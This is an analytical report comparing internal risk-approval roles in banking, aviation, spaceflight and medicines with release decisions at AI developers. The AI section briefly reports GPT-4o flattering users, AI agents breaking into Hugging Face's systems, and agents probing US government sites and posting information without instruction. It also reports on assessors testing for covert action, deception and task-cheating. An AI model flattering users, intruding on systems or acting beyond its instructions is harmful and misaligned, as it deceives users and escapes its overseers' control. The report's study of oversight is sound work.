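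#### Why cautious banks may choose strong officers

A cautious board might avoid risky loans and also hire a powerful chief risk officer. The bank would then have a powerful officer and low losses even if the officer never changed a decision.

Some evidence supports this explanation. The banks that lost most in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 did not strengthen their risk management more than others, as would be expected if banks learned from bad experiences. Their scores were lower than those of other banks in the years that followed. A bank's attitude to risk seems to be fairly stable and to influence both its lending and the status of its risk officer.

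Ellul and Yerramilli dealt with part of this problem by comparing each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of a permanently cautious culture. This method produced the 13.2% estimate. But it can't rule out a change in culture, because a new chief executive who cut risky trading and promoted the CRO in the same year would create the same pattern. Ellul and Yerramilli ran further tests for this and concluded that such changes could not explain the whole result, but they accepted that the two explanations are very difficult to separate.

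The score also measures imperfectly whether an officer can refuse. It doesn't cover vetoes or dismissal, and high pay may give an officer more to lose. Ellul and Yerramilli obtained similar results when they added whether the CRO reported to the board.

#### Reporting to the board or the chief executive

*Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) found that the chief risk officer's reporting line mattered a great deal. The study covers 372 US banks and includes the reporting line for 85 of the larger ones. The average share price of those 85 banks fell by 26% between July 2007 and December 2008.

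After allowing for size, capital and other differences, Aebi and colleagues found that banks whose chief risk officer (CRO) reported directly to the board had returns 24 to 33 percentage points higher than banks with neither reporting line. Banks whose CRO reported to the chief executive had returns 28 to 37 points lower.

These effects are very large, but they rest on seven banks in the first group and six in the second, so one collapse or lucky escape could change the estimates considerably. Aebi and colleagues recorded the reporting lines in 2006, so the crisis cannot have caused them. But a cautious board may have both wanted the CRO to report to it directly and avoided bad mortgages, and the researchers had no statistical means of separating the effect of the reporting line from that of the board's caution. Share prices measure shareholders' losses and leave out most of the harm to the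 public.

Their less famous results give reason not to rely on titles. Having the CRO among the top executives made no significant difference to returns. Banks with a risk committee had lower returns, though returns were higher when the committee met more often. They estimate that a committee had to meet six or seven times a year before its bank did better than a bank without one, and the average committee met about four times. Banks with more independent directors did no better, and in some of the comparisons did worse, so a risk officer with access to the board will not necessarily have its support.

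#### When the law made banks appoint an officer

The Dodd-Frank Act, the main US banking reform after the 2008 financial crisis, gave researchers a better test. It required publicly traded banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to also have a chief risk officer. Some banks already had these, and others had to create them.

*Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compared how risk changed in these two groups, using a sample of 94 banks from 2005 to 2015. The law forced the second group to act, so those banks are less likely to have appointed a CRO out of their own caution. Risk fell after the law passed, but the study found no evidence that the new committees caused the fall, and weak evidence that the new CROs increased risk.

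The researchers later extended the data to 2018. Their summary, *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023), reports that across 120 versions of the analysis, 3% showed significantly lower risk, 14% significantly higher risk and 83% no significant change. They had also planned to compare banks just above and below the size limits, but too few banks were close to $50 billion to test the CRO rule this way. The published article, *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues), concludes that neither requirement had a causal effect on risk.

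This result does not refute Ellul and Yerramilli, who measured how senior and well paid the officer was. Balasubramanyan and colleagues counted a bank as having a CRO if an executive's title contained the word "risk". The law required the officer to report to both the chief executive and the risk committee, but the researchers could not tell from public documents whether this happened. They therefore tested the effect of having a CRO more than the effect of the CRO's power. A law requiring every AI developer to have a Responsible Scaling Officer would probably achieve little unless it also specified what the officer could do.

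Appointing a risk officer may make a company less careful. Banks bought more new and complex derivatives after appointing CROs, and *The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017) suggests that this was because the officers aimed to maximise profit for a given level of risk, which made derivatives attractive. In a press release from the American Sociological Association, Pernell adds that the appointment may have encouraged other managers to be less vigilant. Researchers at an AI developer could react similarly if they expect an approver to find whatever they miss.

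More specific commitments may work better than a new post. *Risk governance*, a study of US bank holding companies after regulators raised their standards, found that those whose boards adopted risk appetite practices performed significantly better. A risk appetite is the amount of risk a company decides in advance to accept. Careful boards may again explain part of this association, but an agreed limit does give a risk officer something definite to enforce.

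### What EU law gives a bank's risk officer

EU law protects a bank's head of risk from a chief executive acting alone. Article 76 of the Capital Requirements Directive, the main EU law on bank governance, requires the head of risk to be an independent senior manager whose separate responsibility is risk management. The bank may not remove this manager without the prior approval of the directors who supervise management. The manager must also be able to go directly to those directors when necessary.

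The directive does not give the officer a veto. The European Banking Authority's (EBA's) 2021 guidelines allow a bank to grant one over decisions made below its top management body, such as a large loan or a trading limit. A bank that does so should define what the veto covers, how managers can appeal and how the management body becomes involved. If the head of risk has a negative view of a proposal, the bank should also use a stricter process to approve it.

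The EBA's *Consultation Paper on draft amended Guidelines on internal governance* (2025) has since proposed changes to the guidelines, but the draft still has a section on the head of risk management. The consultation ran until November 2025, according to banking.vision's *The EBA guidelines on internal governance (EBA/CP/2025/20)* (2025).

Suppose a bank's head of risk refuses a €500 million loan to a property developer. If the bank has given the head of risk a veto, the lending department cannot make the loan on its own. It can appeal, and the management body may overrule the refusal, but the people who wanted the loan then have to defend it to colleagues who did not propose it. Anthropic's policy provides no such appeal if its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer disagree. It also has no equivalent of the rule on removing a bank's head of risk.

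Banking is easier to police because many of its risks can be measured. A risk officer can point out that a loan would take the bank's exposure to property above a limit the board has already set. Regulators also require banks to hold capital against their loans. The models behind these numbers can be badly wrong, as they were before 2008, but the numbers still give an officer a reason to refuse beyond personal judgement. Boards and regulators have no accepted unit for measuring the danger that a new AI model will help someone make a weapon.

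#### Compliance heads at large online platforms

The Digital Services Act applies similar protections to a field whose risks are almost as hard to measure as those of AI. Article 41 requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to have a compliance function that is independent of their operations, with enough authority and resources, and access to the management body. The head of the function must be an independent senior manager who reports directly to that body and cannot be removed without its prior approval.

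The compliance head's job includes making sure that the company identifies and properly reports systemic risks, such as harm to children or elections, and takes reasonable measures against them. The head also organises the yearly outside audit and cooperates with the European Commission. The head can warn the management body about a dangerous feature, but Article 41 does not require the head's consent to a launch.

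Protection against removal is slightly weaker under Article 41 than at a bank. The banking directive gives the decision to the directors who supervise management. Article 41 gives it to the management body without making that distinction, and at some companies that body includes the chief executive.

Even a required assessment does not always happen before a launch. In April 2024, TikTok introduced an app in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching videos. The Act requires a platform to assess risks before adding a feature likely to have a critical effect on them. The Commission suspected that TikTok had not done so, opened proceedings and threatened to suspend the rewards. TikTok withdrew them within days, and in August it made a binding commitment not to reintroduce them in the EU. TikTok's compliance officers may have objected in private, but the visible pressure that stopped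 the feature came from a regulator that could fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

### The risk officers of MF Global and HBOS

Rules on removal matter most when an officer opposes a strategy that the chief executive personally favours. At MF Global, an American futures broker, an officer in this position had access to the board but still lost the dispute.

The company hired Michael Roseman as chief risk officer in 2008, after one of its traders lost $141 million in unauthorised bets on wheat. Jon Corzine, a former head of Goldman Sachs, became chief executive in 2010 and began buying large amounts of bonds issued by financially troubled European governments. Roseman later told a US House subcommittee, in February 2012, that he had warned about the danger to the company's cash and capital. When Corzine wanted to raise the limit on the bonds to $4.75 billion in late 2010,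 Roseman showed the directors what might happen if markets became stressed, and they approved the increase.

MF Global replaced Roseman early in 2011. His successor, Michael Stockman, reported to the chief operating officer and at first considered the bonds an acceptable risk. By autumn the company held more than $6 billion of them. Its trading partners demanded more cash, customers left, and it filed for bankruptcy on October 31.

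The timing does not prove that Roseman lost his job because of his warnings. But the case shows how little a reporting line achieves if the directors trust the chief executive more than the risk officer. The EU rule on removal would have left the decision to remove Roseman with directors who had already sided with Corzine. The limit did work in one respect, because Corzine had to seek the board's approval before going further.

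Paul Moore was head of group regulatory risk at HBOS, a large British bank, in the early 2000s. He told the House of Commons Treasury Committee in February 2009 that he had warned the board that the bank was growing too fast and that its controls had not kept up with its sales culture. The chief executive, James Crosby, dismissed him in a reorganisation, and a manager from the sales side with no background in risk management became the group's risk director.

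HBOS asked the accounting firm KPMG to investigate Moore's complaint, and reported that KPMG had found no merit in it. KPMG was also the bank's auditor, so it had an interest in keeping HBOS as a client. In Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman's experiment, this kind of relationship biased professional auditors even when the client was imaginary.

A parliamentary commission on banking standards found in its April 2013 report on HBOS that the bank's central risk department had been weak by design. The operating divisions had more power than the department meant to challenge them. Successive risk directors lacked experience in risk management and knew that their next promotion would come from another part of the bank. An AI company creates the same problem if it makes approval a two-year post for a rising research manager who expects to return to research.

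The evidence doesn't show that HBOS would have survived if it had kept Moore. His main warnings were about pressure to sell to ordinary customers, while the bank's largest losses came from loans to companies, especially in property. Even a protected officer can miss the largest risks. We also know about both cases because the companies failed, and public inquiries rarely examine banks where an officer objected, left and turned out to be wrong.

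### Boeing employees who act for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does not have enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it lets some Boeing employees do much of the checking on its behalf. One of them might review the test of a new hydraulic valve and decide whether the valve meets the regulations. Boeing pays them, but they are supposed to judge the valve as the FAA would. If they find that it does not comply, Boeing cannot treat that part of the design as approved.

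This arrangement gives an insider legal authority and a detailed standard. For example, the regulations require Boeing to show that everyone can leave a full airliner within 90 seconds with half the exits blocked. A sales director cannot justify 110 seconds by pointing out that the plane uses less fuel.

The weakness is that the employee still depends on Boeing for salary, promotion and the next assignment. In November 2016 Boeing surveyed the staff who did this work. Of those who replied, 39% perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey became public through a House Transportation Committee investigation after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The survey measured perceptions and does not show how many wrong approvals resulted. If almost a third of a company's safety approvers are afraid to report pressure,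 many cases will be missing from its official complaint figures.

The committee's final report in September 2020 also described a failure to pass on evidence. Flight-control software contributed to both crashes by repeatedly pushing the nose down. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when this software activated by mistake, and considered the result catastrophic. The safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds, and a precise standard is of limited use if the person checking it accepts a false assumption like this about how people behave. At least four Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency.

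A law Congress passed in December 2020 requires the FAA to approve each new employee whom a large manufacturer selects for this work, and allows civil penalties for supervisors who interfere with it. The law also set up an expert panel to examine Boeing's safety culture.

The panel reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised the management of these employees in a way that reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation. Some opportunities remained, particularly through pay and the rankings that help decide whom to lay off temporarily, so a manager who can't order an engineer to approve a part can still penalise the engineer for refusing.

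A later case involved an actual refusal. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of about $3.1 million against Boeing for violations in the preceding two years. It alleged that a Boeing employee with delegated authority had determined that a 737 MAX did not comply with standards, and that a colleague had pressured that employee to approve it anyway so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule. The 2020 law was meant to prevent this kind of pressure, but the employee had a standard to cite and a regulator that could punish the interference.

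The FAA can also withdraw the authority it delegates. From 2019 it issued the final safety certificate for every new 737 MAX itself. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume part of the work, on alternate weeks. No regulator has delegated comparable authority to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, so none can withdraw it if the company abuses it. AI developers also have nothing like the aviation regulations, so an AI regulator would have to define a compliant model before it could delegate approval to a company's engineers.

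### NASA's separate technical authority

A piece of insulating foam struck the left wing of the space shuttle Columbia soon after its launch in January 2003. Engineers wanted images of the wing to see how badly it was damaged, but managers did not pursue their requests. The shuttle broke up on its return to Earth on February 1, killing all seven astronauts.

In its report that August, the official investigation board found that NASA had reversed the burden of proof. Engineers normally had to show that a flight was safe, but during the mission they had to prove to sceptical managers that it was unsafe, without the images that might have proved it. An approver who must show that an AI model is dangerous faces the same difficulty if the product team decides which tests to run.

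The board also criticised the fact that NASA's safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for their funding. It recommended an independent authority responsible for technical requirements and for every waiver (permission to fly without meeting a requirement). The authority would get its funding directly from headquarters and have no responsibility for the schedule or budget.

NASA set up such an authority and later divided it among engineering, safety, and health specialists. They work alongside each project but answer to a separate chain of managers. A project manager needs their agreement to depart from a technical requirement. Decisions that involve a risk to people's safety also need their agreement, along with the consent of the people who will take the risk, such as the astronauts, or their representatives.

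Under NASA's rules, a disagreement between a specialist and a project manager goes to the next level of both their chains of command, and can go as far as the administrator, who heads the agency. The manager may proceed in the meantime at the project's own risk, but the next level must be told. This exception weakens the process, which is tolerable when engineers are building a part they can later replace, but much less so when the next step is a launch.

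The system had a public test in June 2006, when NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both declined to approve the launch of the shuttle Discovery because foam on the fuel tank might break off again. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. He argued that the astronauts could shelter in the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged, so the remaining danger was mainly to the vehicle. The two officials recorded their objections but did not appeal, partly because they accepted that the crew could shelter on the station. Discovery launched on July 4 and returned safely.

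The safe landing does not prove that Griffin was right, since an unwise risk usually turns out well. Griffin overruled the refusals, but he had to give reasons and take responsibility because they had reached him, as head of the agency, before the launch. The engineers' requests in 2003 had no such effect. NASA chose caution in August 2024, when it decided to bring Boeing's Starliner capsule home empty because of doubts about its thrusters, although Boeing considered it safe enough for the two astronauts.

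NASA's officials had separate funding, a separate reporting line and a route for appeals, and they held no shares that would rise after a launch. An AI company could copy the reporting line fairly easily, but the approver's funding would still depend on the product's success. The consent rule is harder to copy. Astronauts are few, know the danger and can refuse to fly, whereas the people a dangerous AI model might harm include many who have never used it.

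### The Qualified Person who certifies medicines

A drug company in the EU needs a manufacturing licence, and to keep it must always have at least one Qualified Person available. Directive 2001/83, the main EU law on medicines, requires this person to have a university education in pharmacy, chemistry or a related science, and practical experience in testing medicines. The regulator knows who the person is.

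A company making a batch of 500,000 blood-pressure tablets, for example, has promised the regulator that each tablet will contain between 95% and 105% of the dose on the label. Production staff make the batch, and laboratory staff test samples. The Qualified Person then has to be sure that the company made and checked the batch in line with manufacturing rules and the terms of the medicine's approval. The Qualified Person may rely on colleagues' work but has to be satisfied that the system behind it is sound. Finally, the Qualified Person certifies the batch in a register that inspectors can read.

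The tablets stay in quarantine until the Qualified Person certifies the batch. The company cannot sell them without that signature, so nobody has to discover a problem, call a meeting or persuade the chief executive to stop the sale. If the samples contain only 91% of the dose, the Qualified Person cannot lawfully certify the batch, even if the company badly needs the revenue.

#### The liability behind the signature

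The Qualified Person bears this duty personally. The directive requires member states to enforce it, through administrative measures or a professional code of conduct, and lets them suspend a Qualified Person as soon as proceedings for neglect of duty begin. National law sets the other penalties, which in some countries include prosecution. The company also remains responsible for the medicine and cannot avoid that responsibility by blaming the person who signed.

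This liability partly makes up for an important gap in the directive, which does not give Qualified Persons special protection from dismissal. The company pays them, and a manager could respond to a refusal by finding somebody else, but the replacement would need the same qualifications and would also risk their career by certifying the same defective tablets. In the terms of the invented example with the officer's shares, the law leaves the personal loss from refusing in place but adds a large personal risk from approving. A chief executive who replaced Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer would not face this obstacle, because the successor would break no professional rule by taking a more favourable view of the same report.

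Liability could also make an approver too cautious, as the case against a protected veto suggests. The risk is smaller for a Qualified Person because the rules define fairly clearly when a batch is good enough. They allow certification after some unexpected deviations from the manufacturing process, provided the product still meets its specification and the company has assessed the effect. A Qualified Person who follows the rules carefully can sign without guaranteeing that no patient will be harmed.

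It is difficult to tell how often Qualified Persons refuse, because companies normally reject a bad batch when it fails a laboratory test, before anyone asks for a certificate. The case for the Qualified Person rests mainly on how the law works, whereas the bank studies at least compare many companies over many years.

#### Who has already weighed the benefits

Regulators decide whether a blood-pressure drug's benefits justify its side effects when they approve it after clinical trials. The Qualified Person then only has to confirm that each batch of tablets matches the approved product. An internal approver at an AI developer has to do both jobs, deciding how much danger is acceptable and whether the model is below that level.

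The decision to supply some new treatments can require weighing benefits as well as risks. A cell therapy grown from a patient's own cells may narrowly miss its specification when the patient has no time to wait for another. EU rules allow the company to supply it in exceptional cases to avoid an immediate and serious danger to the patient. The company must assess the risks, but the treating doctor, who knows the patient, decides whether to go ahead, so the Qualified Person does not have to make that judgement.

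AI developers could separate the two jobs in a similar way, without waiting for scientists to agree on what makes a model safe. Before testing starts, the board could decide which results would rule out a release and which benefits it was prepared to count. Before the model could be released, the approver would have to certify three facts: that staff tested the version they intend to release, that the safeguards described in the risk report are switched on, and that the report includes every objection from the people who ran the tests. A law could attach personal liability to a false certificate, because it would be much easier to prove than a poor judgement about risk.

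The board's standard might still be too lax, and a company that sets its own standard has an incentive to choose a convenient one. A drug company can't set its own standard in this way, because it needs the regulator's approval to change the specification of its tablets.

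## Reported release decisions at AI developers

There appears to be no public record of a named officer at a frontier AI developer refusing to approve a launch that the chief executive wanted. Reviewers have advised against products, testers have complained that they had too little time, and at least one company tried out a model without first getting a required approval. Developers have also held models back, sometimes at considerable cost, but they usually announce these decisions as "we" without naming who made them.

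Companies describe their own restraint in detail, while most accounts of ignored objections come from former employees or from people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

### Launches that went ahead

#### GPT-4 in India

In 2022 OpenAI and Microsoft, its main investor, had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review new models before the public used them. Late that year Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some users of its Bing search engine in India without asking the board first.

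In June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times about a Bing test that Microsoft had run without the safety board's prior review. He had heard about the test from others, and said the board did nothing to stop a wider launch once it found out. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used any OpenAI model. It then confirmed that Bing had mixed in results from an early GPT-4 and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand, although the board approved it later. Microsoft's confirmation makes this bypassed check better documented than most.

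OpenAI's directors learned about the test by accident, when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a board meeting, according to an extract from Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* published in The Wall Street Journal in March 2025. The extract also reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the directors that the joint safety board had approved three additions to GPT-4. When the director Helen Toner asked for proof, it turned out that only one had been approved. On another occasion, Altman told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that the legal department had exempted GPT-4 Turbo from the joint safety board's review. Murati checked with the company's top lawyer, who denied saying so.

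In the India case, nobody asked the safety board in time, so there was no decision to overrule. An approver in that position needs to hear about a launch before it happens, and needs someone who will check a claimed exemption, as Murati did.

In November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later said he had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. A law firm's review, which OpenAI summarised in March 2024, attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust and found that it did not arise from concerns about product safety. Whatever the reason, the directors had the formal authority to remove Altman, but more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. A board that backed a risk officer against a popular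 chief executive might face the same pressure.

#### The reviewers of Google's Bard

In March 2023, two Google employees who reviewed AI products tried to stop the release of the Bard chatbot because they thought it made inaccurate and dangerous statements, according to The New York Times. Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that Jen Gennai, who led Google's responsible innovation group, overruled their assessment. The Times reported that Gennai had removed their recommendation from the review document and played down the risks.

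Gennai disputed this, saying that because Bard was an experiment, the reviewers were not supposed to advise on whether to go ahead. Gennai also said that the revised document listed more risks than the reviewers had, and that a group of senior product, research and business leaders made the decision. Google opened Bard to the public that month.

Both sides agree that the reviewers had no veto, but they disagree about which version of the file the senior leaders read. If that version left out the recommendation, the leaders could approve the launch without knowing that they were rejecting anyone's advice.

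#### Testing GPT-4o in a week

OpenAI presented GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. OpenAI's leadership made the decision to release the model and the board could reverse it, as under the later framework.

Three people told The Washington Post anonymously that members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressured to rush through the new tests for catastrophic risk to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. OpenAI had sent invitations to a launch party before testing began. A member of the preparedness team, also anonymous, said one week had been enough to finish the tests but admitted that the schedule was squeezed. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful.

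The Wall Street Journal later reported that the time was nine days and that staff had worked 20-hour days without time to double-check their results. According to its sources, the first results suggested that GPT-4o was safe enough to release, but an analysis after the launch found that it exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion, the ability to change people's beliefs. In an assessment published that August, OpenAI rated the model's persuasion risk as medium, a level at which its framework allowed release.

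None of these accounts includes a recommendation against the launch. Staff wanted more time, but the evidence they had favoured release. Their position resembles that of the hurried boss in Aghion and Tirole's model. A chief executive who controls the launch date also controls how long staff have to gather evidence, and so may never need to overrule anyone.

#### The update that made ChatGPT flatter its users

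On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version praised poor ideas, validated users' doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later, and on May 2 published an account of what had gone wrong.

OpenAI's update had done well in automated tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test that measured flattery, so they had only their impression to weigh against the favourable results. The company decided to launch and later called this the wrong decision, without naming the person who made it. The New York Times reported that November that the team responsible for ChatGPT's manner had shared the testers' unease, and that a trial had shown users were more likely to return to the new version each day.

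OpenAI then promised to treat problems with a model's personality or honesty as reasons to block a launch, even when it cannot measure them precisely and user trials look good. The promise changes what a tester has to prove, but it does not specify who decides whether a tester's impression is serious enough to block a launch.

This account is the best available evidence that staff warned about a release and were right, because OpenAI published it itself. The company had reason to be candid, since millions of people had already seen the problem. If the testers had been wrong, nobody outside the company would have heard about their warning.

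### Decisions to hold back

#### Stronger protections for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025, with stricter protections than any of its earlier models had. These included filters to block help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and tighter security around the model's weights. Staff could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need these protections, though they had not established that it was.

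The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), then Jared Kaplan, held formal authority over this finding. Kaplan told Time magazine that the company wanted to err on the side of caution when unsure. Evidence for this case comes from a company document and a named officer, which is better sourcing than most of these cases have. Both describe the old threshold rule working as intended.

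There is no sign that Amodei disagreed, so the episode doesn't show what would have happened if Kaplan alone had asked for the protections. It also caused no known delay. Eight days before the launch, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard that the model would have to meet, so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. The company called this a minor revision. The change may have been sensible, but it made the standard easier to meet shortly before it applied to the model.

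#### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. The model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting security flaws, so the company gave access to about 50 organisations that could use it to find and fix flaws in important software.

According to the document Anthropic published with the model, its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this restriction. The announcement came five days after Anthropic clarified that it could pause voluntarily. The company gave up a large market for its best model, at least for a time, even though an officer could not have cited a rule requiring it to do so.

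Anthropic's restriction is weak evidence about whether the RSO can stop a release. The RSO's duty to approve "relevant" deployments may have applied, but Anthropic presented the restriction as the company's choice. The company has not reported a disagreement or said who first proposed the restriction. If Amodei favoured it from the start, it would probably have happened without an RSO.

#### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

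OpenAI stopped some of its most important work several times between July and September 2026. After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems, it stopped using frontier models in research clusters for any run that could execute code or reach the internet through tools. It reviewed each of these workloads before letting it resume.

In early August, OpenAI's test results for Astra, then an unreleased model, were strong enough that the company could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official told reporters that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of its plan to delay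 the release.

Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold while staff did smaller runs to gather evidence about the model's behaviour. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused great cost and delay, and estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing power used by the monitored work.

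These were real sacrifices, and the framework's rule on Critical models supported at least some of them. But TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) points out that OpenAI has not said who made the August decision. Altman may have accepted a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), or he may have decided before the group met. Astra was on the market within five weeks of the finding.

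The third pause came in late September. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI halted training of its latest models hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly while searching federal websites. In one case, agents found public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being told to. No government had ordered a halt, and President Trump said the country would not be "putting on brakes". OpenAI resumed training after tightening security and barring internet access for frontier training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

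Altman had little reason to resist. In *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026), Siddiqui reports that Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival developers at a staff meeting earlier that month. Demand for Astra had also left OpenAI so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. A developer in that position loses less by interrupting its research.

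The August changes gave some staff a way to stop work without asking the chief executive. When the monitoring system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that if the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they must pause the run at once. This power lets them delay training and tests, but it does not cover launches. OpenAI published stronger vetoes over training on September 28, too late to explain the August pause, and nobody has publicly reported a leader using one.

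### What happened to the people who assess the risks

#### The preparedness team

OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July 2026, a few weeks after the Hugging Face attack and shortly before the Astra finding. According to the Financial Times, senior people in existing teams took over the preparedness team's work, with different people responsible for biological and cyber risks. Nobody appears to have lost their job. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led the team since February, moved to work on AI systems that improve themselves.

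OpenAI told TNW that it had not disbanded the team. It said it had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The newspaper did not withdraw its report. Both sides accept that named specialists are now responsible for particular risks, so much of the dispute may be about whether those specialists still form a team.

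The reorganisation could help or hinder an approver. Specialists who sit beside the engineers may notice a problem sooner, and warnings sent to a central team can be filed without action. But a specialist inside a product or research group also depends on that group's managers, and it may be harder for anyone to see how several moderate risks add up. OpenAI found and disclosed Astra's possible Critical capability about a week after the reported change, which is some evidence that the assessments still worked.

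#### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in the autumn of 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on October 1, saying the company suspected the three of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. On October 8 the researchers published a letter denying misconduct, and OpenAI defended its decision the next day.

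OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. It said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. Chan (2026) noted in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the company did not publish the details.

Korbak, one of the dismissed researchers, reported being told that the reason for his dismissal was the way he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He replied that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep advanced AI systems open to monitoring, and had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes that OpenAI dismissed the researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.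 *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) links the three researchers to the investigation of the attack.

Both accounts could be partly true, since a researcher can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work, and a company can enforce such a rule more strictly against people who embarrass it. Outsiders would need to see the messages, the policy and how OpenAI treated other staff who shared similar material. OpenAI may have legitimate reasons not to publish the messages. Without this evidence, though, its statement and the researchers' letter are each one side's assertion, although the researchers signed their names and gave details that OpenAI could contradict.

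None of the three researchers was an internal approver, and neither they nor OpenAI have said that they tried to block a release. The case still matters to approvers because researchers like these supply much of the evidence they use. The three wrote that the way OpenAI talked about their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak and work as they used to. Nobody has measured this effect, but it would be rational for a colleague who cannot tell which conversation with METR broke the rules to avoid all of them. California's protection for risk staff may not help either, because it does not cover reports to an outside evaluator such as METR.

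### The outside assessors at OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, five weeks after defending the dismissals, OpenAI announced its pilot of embedded assessments. Altman had promised in September to give independent evaluators access similar to that of employees. The terms of the four assessments differ considerably (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026; Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*; passages quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

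| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Serves mainly OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish some findings |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
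| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | Six weeks from early December, without payment |

None of these terms lets an assessor stop a training run or a release. Transluce can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also approves the people Transluce sends and can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest.

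Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which can veto a release. Transluce can also take disputes about access directly to the committee. If an assessor found that OpenAI's tests missed a dangerous kind of deception, the directors could read the finding themselves instead of relying on a summary by the managers who wanted to launch. But the committee has not promised to act on such a finding or to delay a launch while it reads the report. Transluce's six weeks run into January, and OpenAI can release models in the meantime.

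Outside evaluators can also exert influence by publishing their findings. METR needed approval from OpenAI's legal and communications staff before publishing its account of its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). Transluce now has editorial control over its own report, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information. Transluce also cannot publish results about models used only inside the company, which could include the model that most worries an approver. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

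An organization without formal power can still have an effect by publishing. A METR report that November about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research prompted calls for new regulation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

The critics NPR interviewed thought the access fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. After the October dismissals, an employee with a serious worry might well decide not to contact Apollo. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of assessment,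 that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

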